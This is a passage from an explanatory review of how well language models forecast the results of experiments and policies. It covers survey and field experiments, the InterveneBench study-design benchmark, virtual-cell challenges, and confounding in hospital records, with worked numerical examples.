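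GPT-4's training text might have described the experiments, so Hewitt and colleagues looked separately at those whose results were unpublished and could not have been in that text. For these, the correlation was 0.90. This is good evidence against simple recall of results, although the training text probably described many similar experiments.

Forecasts can correlate highly with results and still get the size of the effects wrong. If three messages change support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 3, 6 and 9 points have a perfect correlation with the results. These forecasts would help someone choose the best message, but would badly mislead them about whether a campaign is worth its cost. GPT-4 tended to overestimate effects. It was also less accurate on a further set of very large studies, each of which compared the effects of many treatments on the same outcome. Some of these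 studies measured behaviour instead of survey answers.

Yaoyu Chen, Yuheng Hu and Yingda Lu (2025) tested language models on 319 field experiments from economics, which measure what people do in ordinary life. Their system predicted 78% of the outcomes correctly, but its accuracy was very uneven, which they attribute partly to gender differences, ethnicity and social norms. Because the experiments came from published research, it is harder to rule out that the models recalled the results than it was with the unpublished surveys.

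Large policies are seldom tested in randomised trials, so a forecaster may have no experiment to learn from. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can at least design a study that would reveal a policy's effect. It uses 744 published studies of real interventions, such as tax reforms and health insurance. A model reads about the policy and its setting but gets no causal graph. It then proposes what to measure, whom to compare and which assumptions to make.

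One common design is *difference-in-differences*. If investment rises by 8% in a region that cut taxes and by 5% in regions that did not, the estimated effect of the tax cut is 3 percentage points. This assumes that investment would have grown at the same rate in all of these regions without the tax cut.

To limit the chance of models remembering published results, the main test used only the 74 studies published in 2025. This is a weaker safeguard than using unpublished results, because economics papers often circulate as drafts for years before publication. GPT-5.1 had the best overall score of any model working alone, 0.578 out of 1. A system called STRIDES, which divides the work among several copies of a model and tries each design on invented data, raised this to 0.665.

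The models did particularly badly at choosing the type of design. GPT-5.1 was right 49.3% of the time, and the best model working alone scored 54.1%. Because 42 of the 74 studies used difference-in-differences, always choosing that design would have scored 57%. The grading compares each proposal with what the original researchers did, so a different but valid design could lose marks. InterveneBench does not score forecasts of policies' effects, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can predict what a policy will do.

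### How new the interventions were

"Held out" covers very different distances from the training data in these tests.

| Forecast | What was new | What the system already had |
|---|---|---|
| Two genes together | The combination | Each gene's effect in the same cells |
| Virtual Cell Challenge, 2025 | The gene, in these cells | Other genes in the same cells, and any outside data |
| Virtual Cell Challenge, 2026 | The cell line | Undisturbed cells from that line, and any outside data |
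| Drug trials from insurance records | Random assignment | Records of people taking the same drugs, and an expert's design |
| Survey experiments | The particular message and question | A great deal of text about people and their opinions |

Forecasts were best when the system or its users had evidence about something close to the intervention. Researchers therefore need to know when an intervention is too far from that evidence. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that experiments in one cell line improved predictions for the other more for genes that behaved similarly in both. If researchers can measure that similarity in advance, a low value could serve as a warning that a forecast is less reliable.

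As in the hospital example, ordinary error bars do not reveal confounding. The raw comparison in LaLonde's data had a standard error of only about $1,150, but its estimate differed from the trial's by $17,000.

A system trained on hospital records might instead check whether its predictions hold at several hospitals, as invariant prediction does. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove that this check can wrongly fail or wrongly pass. Suppose severe patients have a 30% risk of death and mild patients 5% at every hospital, and the system flags 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. At a hospital where half of all patients are severe, 80% of flagged patients are severe, and flagged patients have a 25% risk of death. Where only a fifth of patients are severe, half of flagged patients are severe, and the risk for flagged patients is 17.5%.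 The check fails even though the disease works identically at both hospitals. It can also pass when the disease works differently, because differences in biology and in the mix of patients can cancel out.

The problem is worse when doctors decide which tests to order. A blood result exists only for patients whose doctor was worried enough to order the test, and the order alone helps predict survival. Shahin and colleagues show that tests performed on every patient can resolve the ambiguity in some cases, such as when one test captures everything about the patient's health that affects the outcome and works the same way at every hospital. They also recommend intervening to vary which patients get tested, where possible.
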